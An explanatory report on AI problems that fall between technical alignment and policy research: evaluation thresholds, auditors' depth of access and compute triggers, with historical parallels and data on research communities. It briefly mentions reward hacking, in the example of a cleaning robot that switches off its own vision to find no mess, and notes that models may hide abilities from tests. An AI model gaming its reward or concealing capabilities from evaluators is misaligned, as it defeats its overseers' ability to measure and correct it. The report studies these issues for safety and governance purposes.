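# AI alignment problems that neither technical research nor policy research takes on

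## The two research fields and the problems between them

AI alignment research aims to make artificial intelligence systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and to tell whether they do. Alignment researchers are typically computer scientists, engineers and mathematicians. A second community, which includes more lawyers, economists and political scientists, studies AI policy, or AI governance, which covers the rules, institutions and agreements under which people build and use AI. Both communities worry about the same systems, especially frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day.

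A few problems need both technical and policy knowledge, such as turning test results into legal thresholds, specifying how much of a model an auditor may inspect, and defining the amount of computing power that brings a model under a law. To write a rule that covers only dangerous models, for example, a legislator has to learn from engineers what they can measure, and the engineers have to learn from the legislator how much error the rule can tolerate.

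### What each field does

Technical alignment researchers work on the model itself. They train it, look inside it, try to make it misbehave, and publish methods and experimental results, mostly as machine-learning papers. MATS, a training programme that pairs new researchers with experienced mentors, lists seven tracks for winter 2027 in *Find your fit in AI safety research*. The list gives a fair picture of how people divide the work today. Fellows on the empirical track run experiments in areas including interpretability (working out what goes on inside a model), scalable oversight (supervising a system whose work people cannot fully check) and evaluations. Their mentors come from the AI company Anthropic, research groups such as Redwood Research and Apollo Research, and the British government's AI Security Institute. A smaller theory track covers the mathematics and philosophy of agency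 and safe reasoning.

Policy researchers work on what surrounds the model. Most are employed by think tanks, university institutes and non-profit organisations, and they write reports, legal analyses and briefs for officials. The policy track at MATS covers regulatory and institutional analysis, but also "the technical systems that make governance enforceable". At least one large programme therefore treats some of the work that falls between the fields as policy research. MATS puts evaluations, which supply the measurements that any such system would use for enforcement, on its empirical track.

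### How the division formed

Two documents from the 2010s show the line being drawn, one from each side. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, gave machine-learning researchers a list of safety problems they could start on at once. Three of the six authors worked at Google Brain, and the others at OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. Their subject was accidents: cases where a designer had a certain task in mind and the resulting system did something harmful and unexpected. They illustrated five kinds of accident with an imaginary office-cleaning robot:

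- It knocks over a vase because that way it can clean faster (a negative side effect).
- It switches off its own vision so that it finds no mess (reward hacking).
- It must tell rubbish from belongings although people can only rarely check its choices (scalable oversight).
- It tries out a wet mop on an electrical outlet (unsafe exploration).
- It carries its office habits onto a factory floor (distributional shift).

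*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* proposes experiments for each of its problems but says little about policy. Amodei and colleagues wrote that they "strongly support" work on policy, privacy, security, fairness and economics, then turned to accidents. They mention policy again near the end, in one line of a list of related themes. This was a sensible way to limit a paper, but choosing problems "ready for experimentation today" left out questions that no experiment alone can settle, such as how much risk a law should tolerate. Later researchers have returned to the list with this kind of omission in mind. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) matches three of the problems with real cases and looks for what the original categories miss.

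The founding agenda for policy research, *AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2018), came two years after the technical one. Dafoe, a political scientist, was then at Yale and at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In an 80,000 Hours interview from the period, *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world*, he described a new governance centre of "almost a dozen" people. According to a notice for one of his talks, CISAC's *Governing the AI Revolution*, the work must draw on social science and policy expertise.

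Dafoe distinguished AI safety, which deals with how people build AI, from AI governance, which deals with the institutions and contexts in which they build and use it. He added in a footnote that the two terms can serve as "exclusive (and exhaustive)" categories for the work that beneficial AI requires. He identified three clusters within governance and compared them to parts of city planning. The technical landscape is like the price and strength of steel, AI politics is like the quarrels among developers and residents, and ideal governance is like the master plan.

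Despite the footnote, Dafoe did not treat the two fields as fully separate. In his section on the technical landscape, he asked whether outsiders could observe the features that make a system safe, since external oversight would depend on it. He also listed technical verification among the arrangements worth studying. A later essay from the Future of Humanity Institute urged the two fields to "be in conversation with each other". Still, a researcher who sorts problems into those about the model and those about the institution will have trouble placing a measurement of the model that an institution must act on.

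### Three problems that need both

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. Suppose a law requires extra safeguards once a model could give a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon, and a new model answers 130 of 200 questions on laboratory procedure correctly. Somebody has to decide whether 65% meets the capability threshold, the level of ability at which a duty or safeguard begins to apply. Some developers have written such thresholds into their safety frameworks, the published policies on which dangers they test for and how they will respond.

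An engineer can report the score and its margin of error, which for 200 questions is nearly seven percentage points either way. The score does not determine what percentage counts as "substantial help", or whether it is worse to burden a harmless model or to miss a dangerous one. It may also understate the model's ability. Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2024), in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, point out that when a model fails a test, the tester often cannot know whether it lacks the ability or the test failed to bring it out. Tests of behaviour therefore give only a lower bound on what a model might do. A multiple-choice score may also be a poor measure of practical help in a laboratory. This is a doubt about the test's construct validity, or whether it measures what it is supposed to measure.

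The second problem concerns auditors' access to models. An audit is an independent examination of a model or its developer against a stated standard or claim. A statute might promise auditors "appropriate access", which could mean black-box, grey-box or white-box access. With black-box access, an auditor sees only the model's inputs and outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal values, such as the scores the model assigns to each possible next word. White-box access lets the auditor see and work on the whole model, including its weights, the numbers it acquired in training.

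Shallow access to a model can mislead an auditor, according to earlier work by Casper and others that Reuel and colleagues cite, but deeper access creates risks for the developer. Research they review found that an outsider can use the scores a model gives to possible next words to work out a proprietary fact about its internal dimensions, though how much practical danger this poses is unclear. One possible solution is secure hardware on which an auditor runs tests without holding the unencrypted weights, but no practice is established yet. Anyone drafting a law on audit access must know what each depth of access would reveal and weigh trade secrets against the public's interest in a sound audit.

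For the last of the three, consider a compute trigger: an amount of training computation above which a law applies to a model or its developer. Engineers count this computation in FLOP, floating-point operations, the single steps of arithmetic that a computer performs. A common rule of thumb for language models is

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

where parameters are the model's adjustable numbers and tokens are the word fragments in its training text. A model with 100 billion parameters that trains on 15 trillion tokens uses about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the trigger stands at 10²⁵, the model escapes. But suppose the developer had an older model of the same size write 10 trillion of those tokens. Generating text takes roughly two operations per parameter per token, so this step costs another 2 × 10²⁴, and the total comes to 1.1 × 10²⁵. Whether the law applies now depends on whether writing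 the training data counts as training.

Reuel and colleagues call this uncertainty about auxiliary processes an open problem. They raise a similar problem about quantisation (using less precise numbers) and drop-out (switching off random parts of the network during training). They also question the measure itself, because a smaller model with well-targeted training can outperform a larger one.

### Technical AI governance

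This kind of work has been called technical AI governance for some years. Reuel and colleagues, 33 authors from universities, policy institutes and a few companies, define it as "technical analysis and tools for supporting the effective governance of AI". By governance they mean the processes and structures through which people make, implement and enforce decisions about AI. Technical work can show where a decision is needed, help people choose between options, or make a rule enforceable.

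The paper, revised in 2025, arranges the field as a grid. One side lists six capacities, the things a person governing AI would want to be able to do. The other lists four targets: data, compute (the computing hardware and its use), models and algorithms, and deployment.

| Capacity | Meaning | An open problem |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment | Evaluating systems and their effects on society | Knowing whether an evaluation measures what it should |
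| Access | Letting outsiders examine systems and data | Finding out what research each depth of access permits |
| Verification | Checking claims about a system | Confirming which data a developer trained on |
| Security | Guarding systems against theft and tampering | Protecting a model's weights |
| Operationalisation | Turning principles, laws and goals into technical procedures and standards | Choosing which property of a system a rule should target |
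| Ecosystem monitoring | Following AI development and its impacts | Estimating a system's impact before release |

Each of the first four capacities has a separate cell for each target, while operationalisation and ecosystem monitoring span all four targets. Other work also uses the grid. For example, *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* (2026) applies the six capacities to AI in foreign policy.

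Auditor access has its own cell in the grid, where access meets models and algorithms. The other two problems are in the operationalisation row, under translating governance goals into policies and requirements, although they draw on assessment for their measurements. That entry has only two of the paper's 101 example research questions: which properties of a system reliably indicate risk, and how to standardise technical requirements when nobody can fully explain a model's behaviour. The paper's reader guide, which is sorted by technical background, lists the entry only for applied machine-learning researchers. The small number of questions does not mean the problem is small, and this may be the hardest part of the grid to put as a purely technical question.

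In *An Overview of Technical AI Governance*, a talk based on the paper, Bucknall (2025) said that information would have to move in both directions between engineers and policymakers. For a compute trigger, engineers might propose several ways of counting compute. Policymakers would then look at which models each method would cover and reply that they want only a handful, so the threshold must be high, and the engineers would have to start again. Bucknall thought such an exchange would be quite challenging to set up. He used watermarking, which embeds a hidden signal in AI-generated content, as an example of what happens without one. Policymakers took it up enthusiastically while engineers were still unsure whether a watermark could survive deliberate attempts to defeat it.

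Reuel and colleagues treat technical AI governance as part of AI governance. They say it overlaps with safety and alignment but is distinct from them because it is "not aimed at directly improving the safety of AI systems". *Pluralism in AI Governance* (2026) describes the traditional meaning of technical alignment as a system's capacity to carry out its operator's intentions faithfully. Under that definition, alignment research succeeds when it makes a model behave better. A rule for counting FLOP or a contract that gives an auditor access does not change the model, so work on either would not usually count as alignment research. But this definition is narrow. If alignment includes being able to tell whether a system does what people intend, sound audits and meaningful compute thresholds are part of it.

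### Two claims

Complaints about these problems tend to combine two claims. The first is that the problems get too little work. David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher, made a broad version of this claim in the talk *Sociotechnical AI safety*, where he said that almost everything people usually discuss as technical work falls into one category and that researchers should do much more to support governance. The second claim is that the problems are neglected because the two fields have divided the subject between them. Dafoe's agenda contains an undeveloped version of this claim in its general advice that questions are more likely to be neglected when they fall outside the focus of traditional research communities.

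Neither claim is obviously right in 2026. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Dafoe listed among the safety organisations of 2018, now has a technical governance team, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes six of its papers at a single workshop. One examines how far spreading training over many sites would undermine controls on computing power. In *Second Workshop on Technical AI Governance Research*, the workshop's organisers, Soder and Wei, report growing interest but say that the field still "lacks a consistent, dedicated venue". Researchers and policymakers also meet at shared events. *London Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026) reports more than 200 participants from both groups, with governance on the programme beside interpretability. *Technical Innovations for AI Policy 2026* reports that a recurring theme at a Washington conference the same month was that evaluations,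 standards and safety frameworks are not keeping pace with what policymakers ask of them.

Crowded conferences and slow progress are both weak evidence about whether a problem is neglected. People can discuss a problem for years without anyone being paid to solve it, and progress can be slow because the problem is hard. Even if too few people are working on a problem, the cause may be that companies hold the necessary data or that funders prefer other work, rather than the split between the fields.

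## Arguments for why these problems go unclaimed

Decades before anyone tried to regulate AI, people who worked on nuclear power and pesticides argued about questions that seemed partly scientific and partly political. Their work explains fairly well why neither engineers nor legislators can set a safety threshold alone, but it explains less well why nobody would try to set one.

### Questions that science cannot answer

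Alvin Weinberg, in *Science and Trans-Science* (1972), used the word "trans-scientific" for questions of fact that people can ask in scientific terms but that science cannot answer. In one of his examples, experiments at high doses had shown that 30 roentgens of X-rays double the mutation rate in mice. If the effect is proportional to the dose, then 150 millirems, close to the yearly exposure that standard-setters accepted at the time, should raise the rate by half a percent. To check this directly, an experimenter would need about 8 billion mice for 95% confidence, or 195 million for 60% confidence.

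Reactor accidents posed a similar problem. Engineers listed the ways components could fail, combined the probabilities, and estimated roughly one catastrophe per reactor every 10 million years, but they could not prove that the list was complete. To measure the rate directly, someone would have to run 1,000 reactors for 10,000 years, and could expect only one accident in that time.

Weinberg thought that science could not answer some questions for three reasons: some answers cost too much to get, individual human behaviour varies too much to predict, and some questions, such as which research deserves money, are questions of value rather than fact. Setting an AI threshold involves all three. A catastrophe may be too rare for anyone to measure its rate by waiting for several to happen. Whether a novice would carry out an attack with a model's help depends on the novice, and how much risk to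 accept is a value judgement.

Unlike a mouse, an AI model is easy to copy, so a tester can run one millions of times. By a standard statistical rule, if n independent tests produce no failures, the failure rate is below roughly 3/n with 95% confidence. Three million tests without a failure would therefore put the rate below roughly one in a million at that confidence level, provided that the tests resembled real use, which is hard to show. AI also changes faster than mice do, so a result about one model may not hold for its successor.

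A letter to the journal *Minerva*, also headed *Science and Trans-Science*, argued that Weinberg had mixed questions that science can never answer with questions that it cannot answer yet. In AI, how much access an auditor needs is largely a question of the second kind, because researchers can give auditors different depths of access and compare what they find. Whether writing synthetic training data counts as training, under a law that applies above a compute threshold, is hardly a trans-scientific question, because it needs someone to write a definition and defend it.

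Weinberg's argument also doesn't imply that people will leave trans-scientific questions alone. Scientists fought bitterly over low-level radiation, and he complained that neither side would admit science couldn't resolve the question. He wanted them to say where science ended, so that court-like hearings and ordinary politics could deal with the rest.

### Science done for regulators

Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science policy and law, studied the people who do have to answer such questions. She set out the idea of "regulatory science" in *The Fifth Branch* (1990), a book about scientific advisers to government. According to Nerlich's (2014) short history of the term, others had already come close to the idea. Mark Rushefsky wrote of regulatory science in 1986, and Liora Salter wrote of "mandated science" in 1988.

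*Procedural Choices in Regulatory Science* (Jasanoff, 1993) compares regulatory science with ordinary research. University scientists look for original and significant results, publish them, and answer to their peers, with no fixed deadline. Scientists who work for a regulator produce studies and data analyses, often unpublished, on a timetable set by statute or political pressure, and they answer to legislators, courts and the media. Jasanoff adds that these are ideal types and that real science seldom fits neatly into either.

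She also disagreed with Weinberg about procedure, concluding from four American cases that negotiation between experts and officials works better than court-like confrontation. In the late 1970s, when the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) was revising its ozone standard, its advisory panel found fault with the science. The agency turned to a friendlier committee, declared that the meaning of "adverse health effect" was a policy matter outside the panel's role, and was sued. In the next review it let its advisers discuss that definition and the method of risk assessment, and they came to support it.

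With the pesticide Alar, by contrast, an advisory panel acting more or less as a judge rejected the agency's animal studies. The EPA held off, later tests apparently confirmed the cancer risk, and the manufacturer withdrew the product under public pressure. Four cases are a small sample, and Jasanoff acknowledged that the EPA had also improved its risk assessment between the two ozone reviews. Still, setting an AI threshold would resemble the ozone case, where the advisers could not usefully review the numbers without discussing what counted as harm.

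In the cases Jasanoff describes, scientists, officials and interest groups all wanted to decide the question, and they used the labels "science" and "policy" to settle who had the right to interpret the evidence. She argues in *Expertise and Regulatory Science* that advisers and officials create the boundary between the two as they give and take advice. The complaint about AI is nearly the opposite, that each side is content to leave a question to the other. One possible reason is that the EPA had a legal duty to set an ozone standard, so whoever controlled the definition controlled the outcome. If so, people should start to compete over AI thresholds once an agency has to set them.

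### The factual part and the value judgement

A small invented example shows how the two parts of a threshold fit together. Suppose 5% of new models are dangerous, and a test flags 90% of the dangerous ones and 10% of the harmless ones. For 1,000 models the results are:

| | Fails the test | Passes the test | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Harmless | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

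Of the 140 models that fail the test, 45 are dangerous, so a model that fails has a 32% chance of being dangerous. This is lower than most people would guess for a test that catches 90% of dangerous models. It is low because harmless models are so much more common that even the small share of them that fail outnumber the dangerous ones.

Should a regulator impose safeguards on a model that fails? Let F be the cost of a false alarm (burdening a harmless model) and M the cost of a miss (leaving a dangerous model without safeguards). If p is the chance that the model is dangerous, then doing nothing costs pM on average, and acting costs (1 − p)F. Acting is better when

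pM > (1 − p)F, or equivalently p > F / (F + M).

If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the cutoff is 1/11, or about 9%, so the regulator should act on a 32% chance. If the two are equally bad, the cutoff is 50% and the regulator should leave the model alone. At a 32% chance, the regulator should act only if a miss is more than 95/45, or about 2.1, times as bad as a false alarm.

A model that passes still has a 0.6% chance of being dangerous (5 out of 860), so if a miss is more than 171 times as bad as a false alarm, the regulator should impose safeguards even on a model that passes. The test therefore affects the decision only when that ratio is between about 2 and 171. Someone who thinks the ratio is 1 and someone who thinks it is 1,000 could agree on every technical detail of the test and both consider it irrelevant to the decision.

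No experiment can determine the right ratio, because it depends on how people weigh lives against delayed or abandoned products, and on whose losses they count. Even a legislature that has agreed on a ratio cannot write the rule, because the rule also depends on what share of models are dangerous. If the ratio stays at ten to one but 1% of models are dangerous instead of 5%, a failed test means an 8.3% chance of danger. That is just under the cutoff, so the regulator should no longer act. For frontier models this share is very uncertain, since there have been few models and few disasters to count.

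How engineers should design the test also depends on the ratio. Suppose they can adjust it to catch 60% of dangerous models and flag 1% of harmless ones. Among 1,000 models at the original 5% base rate, the adjusted test would produce 20 misses and about 10 false alarms, compared with 5 misses and 95 false alarms before. If the regulator acts on every failed test, the original version is better only when a miss is at least 5.7 times as bad as a false alarm. So engineers need to know the ratio to choose a pass mark, but legislators can't see the consequences of the ratio they choose until they know which tests are possible.

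### An "appropriate" level of accuracy

The European Union's AI Act raises the same problem in law. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems, such as those in medical devices or law enforcement, to reach "an appropriate level of accuracy". *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch et al., 2026) uses melanoma-detection software as an example to examine what a developer would have to decide to comply. It identifies four decisions that require both technical and value judgments.

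The developer has to choose how to measure the program's performance. If 2 moles in 1,000 are malignant, a program that calls every mole benign is right 99.8% of the time but useless. Its recall, the share of melanomas it finds, would be zero. Precision, the share of its warnings that are correct, also matters, because false warnings put patients through needless examinations and worry. The developer must then decide how to balance the two. The F-score, a popular measure that combines them, has a parameter for this, but the parameter's effect is not linear, so an outsider who sees only the final score has trouble working out which kind of error the developer cared about more.

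The developer next has to choose test data. A dataset is difficult to balance by sex, ethnicity, age and diagnosis all at once unless it is very large, and a compromise can hide poor results for a group such as Black women. Finally, the developer needs a pass mark, which depends on how the software will be used. Software that replaces a dermatologist's check-ups should do better than the dermatologist, while software that only supplements visits to a family doctor might be acceptable with a lower score.

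Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues also question an assumption in the formula above. A developer could multiply one type of error by a factor for its relative importance, but this assumes that a patient's death and the efficiency of a health service can be measured on one scale, which some ethicists reject. Their paper is a legal analysis and does not record how developers behave. It also deals with an easier case than a frontier model, because melanoma researchers can check the software against human-labelled images. There is no comparable set of correct answers for testing whether a chatbot would help somebody build a weapon.

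Frontier developers mostly leave the value judgement implicit. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), they tend to express acceptable risk through capability thresholds, which use a model's ability as a proxy for the likelihood and severity of harm. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) consider it more principled to limit the risk directly. For example, a risk threshold might state that the chance of cybercriminals using a system to cause X amount of damage must not rise by more than Y percentage points. This makes X and Y explicit, so people can debate them, but someone still has to choose both and then estimate the risk.

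A phrase like "must not rise" also needs a baseline, and developers choose different ones. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* warns that a moving baseline could let total risk climb unnoticed. If each new model is allowed to be 10% riskier than the one before, ten releases can multiply the risk by 2.6 even though each one complies.

### Proposed mechanisms of neglect

None of this yet explains a shortage of work, because difficult questions that need two kinds of expertise can attract plenty of researchers, as those in climate science have. Counts of papers and jobs can show how much work exists on the AI problems, but explaining any shortage requires knowing what keeps people away.

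The most commonly suggested reason is that this work does little for a researcher's career. Jasanoff's comparison implies that a scientist who wants professional recognition has little reason to produce unpublished analyses for a regulator. *Building Technology to Drive AI Governance*, an essay from the research organisation Transluce, makes a similar point about AI, calling measurement and evaluation work "less glamorous than capabilities research". A neighbouring area provides a little evidence. *The Policy Deficit in AI x Social-Emotional Learning Research* (2026) examined papers on AI and the teaching of social and emotional skills, and found an association between publication venue (journal or conference) and whether a paper stated policy implications. It suggests that conferences, where much AI research first appears, favour technical novelty, and that reviewers do not ask about policy.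 It also reports that the smaller samples in conference papers do not explain the pattern.

The study supports the mechanism only weakly. It shows an association in one small field, and researchers who care about policy may prefer journals. Adding a paragraph on policy implications also falls far short of working out a threshold.

Hiring and funding may matter too. According to *Building Technology to Drive AI Governance*, the work needs "a rare combination of technical skill and governance sensibility", and the organisations that do it are small. Divisions like the one between the tracks at MATS may also discourage people, but showing this would require data on rejected applicants and unfunded proposals.

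*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that companies will tend to underfund safety research because it has large upfront costs and the results also benefit competitors who did not pay for them. A good method for setting thresholds would be especially easy to copy. The paper says that "we should strongly suspect" an undersupply, and the argument can't support much more than that without measurements. But the same argument applies to nearly all exploratory safety research, so it cannot explain why problems between the two fields would fare worse than others.

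Others argue that these problems go unclaimed because policymakers have no regular way to tell researchers which findings they need, even though technical findings reach policymakers through think tanks and advocates. Supporters of a two-way exchange, like the one Bucknall described, often point to nuclear arms control. In 1960 the United States expanded Vela Uniform, a research programme for detecting underground explosions, because negotiators could not verify a ban on nuclear tests without it. The resulting seismology helped make the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 verifiable. The precedent shows that governments can commission the research they need, but the process took more than three decades, and governments owned the weapons, whereas private companies own frontier models.

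Part of this channel already exists in Europe. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) has authors from the European AI Office, which oversees general-purpose models under the AI Act, and from outside evaluators such as METR and RAND. They thank participants in the AI Office's Network of Evaluators workshops. This fits the idea that a legal duty to decide draws people to a question. Defenders of the missing-channel argument can reply that the AI Office is implementing an existing law, and that legislators considering a new one have nothing similar. A jointly written paper also does not prove that the regulator got the numbers it needed.

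The last proposed mechanism is that each field assumes the other will supply the number. Legal texts do leave such decisions to others. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) describes how regulators require evaluations but leave the technical detail to industry practice. For the AI Act's accuracy rule, the legislature left the detail to European standards bodies. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect those bodies to avoid the hard value questions and write mainly about procedure. The choice would then pass to the company selling the system, and finally to whichever authority checks its compliance.

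That chain shows who passed the decision on, but not what they were thinking. A legislator may have left out a number believing that engineers would find it, or knowing that a company would end up choosing it. Interviews with drafters and researchers could show which. Until someone conducts them, it is a reasonable guess that each side assumed the other would do it.

### Rival explanations

Developers' secrecy may hold this work back more than any division between fields. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists unequal access to information among the main obstacles for policymakers, along with gaps in scientific understanding and competitive pressure. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) argues that commercial incentives may keep companies from studying, or publicising, findings that could hurt sales or invite regulation. It cites lawsuits against Character.AI over chatbots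 that allegedly encouraged self-harm among teenagers. Allegations in a lawsuit are poor evidence that a company avoided research. Even so, a team with perfect legal and technical training could not estimate the base rate in the example above without data that companies hold.

Secrecy explains the neglect of some problems better than others. A researcher can draft alternative definitions of training compute without confidential data, which is needed only to see which models each definition would cover. If little work has been done even on the drafting, secrecy cannot be the whole reason.

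Some people who lobby governments about AI risk think the problem is a lack of political will. They say that companies and governments are not using the safety measures they already have, so better thresholds would make little difference. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* gives this view some support. It reports that researchers had predicted some of the past year's prominent incidents and had known for years how to mitigate them, but that market incentives alone were not enough to prevent them.

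*Building Technology to Drive AI Governance* argues instead that voters and policymakers already want to regulate AI but lack the measurements, cheap evaluation tools and well-specified options to do it well. Its best example is from climate policy. Oil and gas operations were leaking large amounts of methane, and infrared imaging made the leaks measurable from space, which led the EU to require satellite-verified standards for fuel imports. Transluce builds evaluation tools, so the essay also argues for Transluce's own work. The example suggests that a lack of political will and a lack of measurement can reinforce each other, because politicians are slow to demand what nobody can check and few people pay to develop a measurement that no rule requires.

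Legislators may also leave a term vague on purpose. EU product-safety laws traditionally state the required result and leave the technical means to standards, so that the law does not go out of date as technology changes. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues think the accuracy rule has to be open-ended because it covers such different uses. There was a similar case for caution over frontier models in 2024, when *From Principles to Rules* described compute thresholds as only an initial filter for deciding whom to regulate and said it was still unclear what the regulated developers should have to do. A number that a legislature fixes too early could be wrong and hard to change.

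A gap in a statute is a sign of neglect only if nobody later fills it. In sectors such as machinery, standards bodies have usually filled the gaps, and the European approach has worked. It will work less well for AI if the standards describe how to document a choice but don't help anyone make it.

A remaining objection is that experts should not supply some of these numbers at all. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) recommends that rules target the uses and impacts of AI rather than its technical specification, and that regulators use technical proxies sparingly, after weighing risks, benefits and alternatives. A compute trigger is such a proxy. Weinberg would have agreed that a dispute over values needs a political decision, and a precise figure from an engineer can make an unresolved dispute of this kind look settled.

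This is a good reason not to let an engineer choose the ratio of M to F, but a less persuasive reason to have no threshold. A rule about impacts also needs someone to measure the impacts and decide how much is too much. A regulator who declines to choose a ratio still acts as if there were one. In the example, leaving the flagged models alone makes sense only if a miss is at most about twice as bad as a false alarm.

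## Publication counts, staffing figures and expert surveys

Nobody seems to have counted the people who work on capability thresholds, auditors' access or compute triggers, or added up their funding. Researchers have collected related data on who co-authors papers, which papers policy documents cite, how many people AI safety organisations employ, and which topics specialists think promising. These figures show fields that are partly separate and growing fast, but they give only hints about the problems that fall between those fields.

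### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured the distance between AI safety and AI ethics. They associate safety with robustness, control and catastrophic risk, and ethics with fairness, accountability and present harms. They collected 102,329 papers published at twelve AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. They used keywords and then a language model to identify 6,442 of these as safety or ethics papers.

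Their main measure is homophily, the tendency to work with one's own kind. They built a network of authors with at least two of the papers, linked any two who had written together, and calculated the share of links that stayed within one camp. That share was 83.1%, compared with about 50% if two camps of equal size linked up at random.

The share of links that were within the camp was 73.5% for safety researchers and 68.2% for ethics researchers. The overall share is higher than both because a link between the camps counts once in the total but lowers the score of each camp. For every 100 links between the camps, there are about 277 within safety and 214 within ethics, so 491 of 591 links, or 83.1%, are within a camp.

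That sum works only if every author belongs to one camp or the other. Yet by the study's own keyword scores, 51% of the 4,564 authors are "mixed", because their papers contain terms from both fields. An author with purely safety papers and an author with purely ethics papers could never share a link, since the paper they wrote together would count towards both their records. So the calculation apparently put mixed authors into whichever camp they were closer to, and the 83.1% hides the fact that half of the regular authors have some connection to both. (Some may owe the label to a stray keyword, as only 9.5% of the papers are mixed.)

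Roytburg and Miller also argue that contact between the camps depends on very few people. The 1% of authors with the most co-authors, about 46 people, lie on 58% of the shortest co-authorship chains between safety and ethics researchers. But when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random and kept the links as they were, the figure was still 52.9%. Most of the dependence therefore comes from the general shape of the network, in which a few prolific authors connect everyone. Their figures on distance are better evidence of a divide. A chain of five links or fewer connects 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5% when the labels are random. The separation is real but modest, and it is hard to know whether it is unusual without the same figures for other pairs of subfields.

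For the problems in this report, the split between safety and ethics research is only a proxy for the split between technical and policy research. The twelve conferences exclude law journals and think-tank reports, where much policy research appears. The two splits also differ because many policy researchers are classed as safety researchers. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026), which compares 1,770 ethics papers with 1,780 safety papers, lists the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), RAND and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative among its safety organisations.

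They also found more overlap between the fields than the co-authorship figures might suggest. One of them read the title and abstract of every paper and assigned it up to three categories of risk. Papers in both fields raised concerns about faulty benchmarks, opaque training data and inadequate governance, though ethics papers tended to treat governance as a way to assign liability and safety papers as a way to make systems reliable. The two fields' abstracts have also become more similar in wording over the years, mainly because safety papers have adopted language closer to that of ethics papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that part of the recent convergence may come from researchers using the same AI tools to write.

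Two groups can study the same problem for years without working together. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call this "compartmentalized coexistence" and think it lets issues at the intersection go unaddressed. The term would fit auditing if ethics researchers examined hiring software for bias, safety researchers examined frontier models for dangerous abilities, and neither group read the other's work on access. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's data show that the groups share topics, but not whether auditing is divided in this way.

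Papers about governance are rare at the main machine-learning conferences. ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS accepted about 2,300 AI safety papers between 2019 and 2026, according to an automated classification of titles and abstracts. Of these, 657 were on interpretability, 55 on tests for dangerous capabilities and 26 on policy and governance. These counts don't show how much governance research exists, because someone with a new definition of training compute, for example, would probably send it to a law journal or publish it through a policy institute. But a researcher who follows only these conferences will probably seldom come across the subject.

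Any such count depends heavily on how safety is defined. The same classification gives 215 safety papers for 2019 to 2023. *Still a drop in the bucket*, from the Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown University, used a very broad definition and included far more publications. It estimated a total of about 45,000 for 2018 to 2023, which was still only about 2% of all AI research.

### Which research policy documents cite

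Citations in policy documents can be a sign that technical findings reach policymakers. In *Science cited in policy documents*, Fang, Dudek and colleagues (2024) looked for 18.3 million publications from 2010 to 2019, drawn from across the sciences, in the reference lists of Overton, a database of documents from governments, think tanks and international bodies. They found that 3.9% of the publications were cited in at least one policy document. The share was 12.34% for the social sciences and humanities, 0.93% for mathematics and computer science, and 0.62% for physical sciences and engineering.

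The thirteenfold difference is weaker evidence than it seems for the idea that policymakers don't hear from technical researchers, because the comparison is unfair to computer science in some ways. Fang and colleagues could match only publications with a DOI, a permanent identifier that many preprints and conference papers lacked, and machine-learning researchers publish much of their work in those forms. Policy documents cited about 0.4% of the conference papers in the dataset, against 4.4% of journal articles. The category that includes computer science also includes pure mathematics, which few ministries have reason to cite.

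Policy documents had cited 6.47% of publications from 2010 but only 0.78% of those from 2019, because citations take years to build up. The data end in June 2020, before legislators had begun to write laws about frontier models, so the study can serve as a baseline. Researchers could repeat it for AI papers published since 2023, ideally including preprints.

Citations would still miss a good deal. An official may learn the crucial fact in a meeting, and a report may cite a paper without using it. Citations also don't record requests from legislators to engineers.

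### What specialists consider promising

Surveys can ask directly where more work would help. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, ran the most detailed one. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, invited 515 researchers to rate 105 areas of technical research on the reliability and security of AI, and 53 replied between December 2024 and March 2025. Respondents chose the categories they knew about and said how far they agreed, from 1 to 5, with two statements about each area:

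- Importance: solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage.
- Tractability: an extra $10 million over two years would produce significant, measurable progress.

The score for an area is its average importance multiplied by its average tractability, so the maximum is 25. These are some of the results:

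| Rank | Research area | Importance | Tractability | Score | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forecasting new abilities as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 | 3–4 |
| 2 | Evaluations for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.22 | 3 |
| 5 | Evaluations of hacking ability | 4.50 | 4.25 | 19.13 | 4 |
| 6 | Detecting hidden or unmeasured abilities | 4.38 | 4.25 | 18.59 | 16 |
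| 14 | Evaluation methods and metrics | 4.14 | 4.20 | 17.40 | 14–15 |
| 29 | Transparency | 4.13 | 3.63 | 14.95 | 8 |
| 49 | Monitoring and verification built into hardware | 3.57 | 3.50 | 12.50 | 6–7 |
| None | Auditing mechanisms | – | – | – | 2 or fewer |
| None | Automating regulatory compliance | – | – | – | 2 or fewer |

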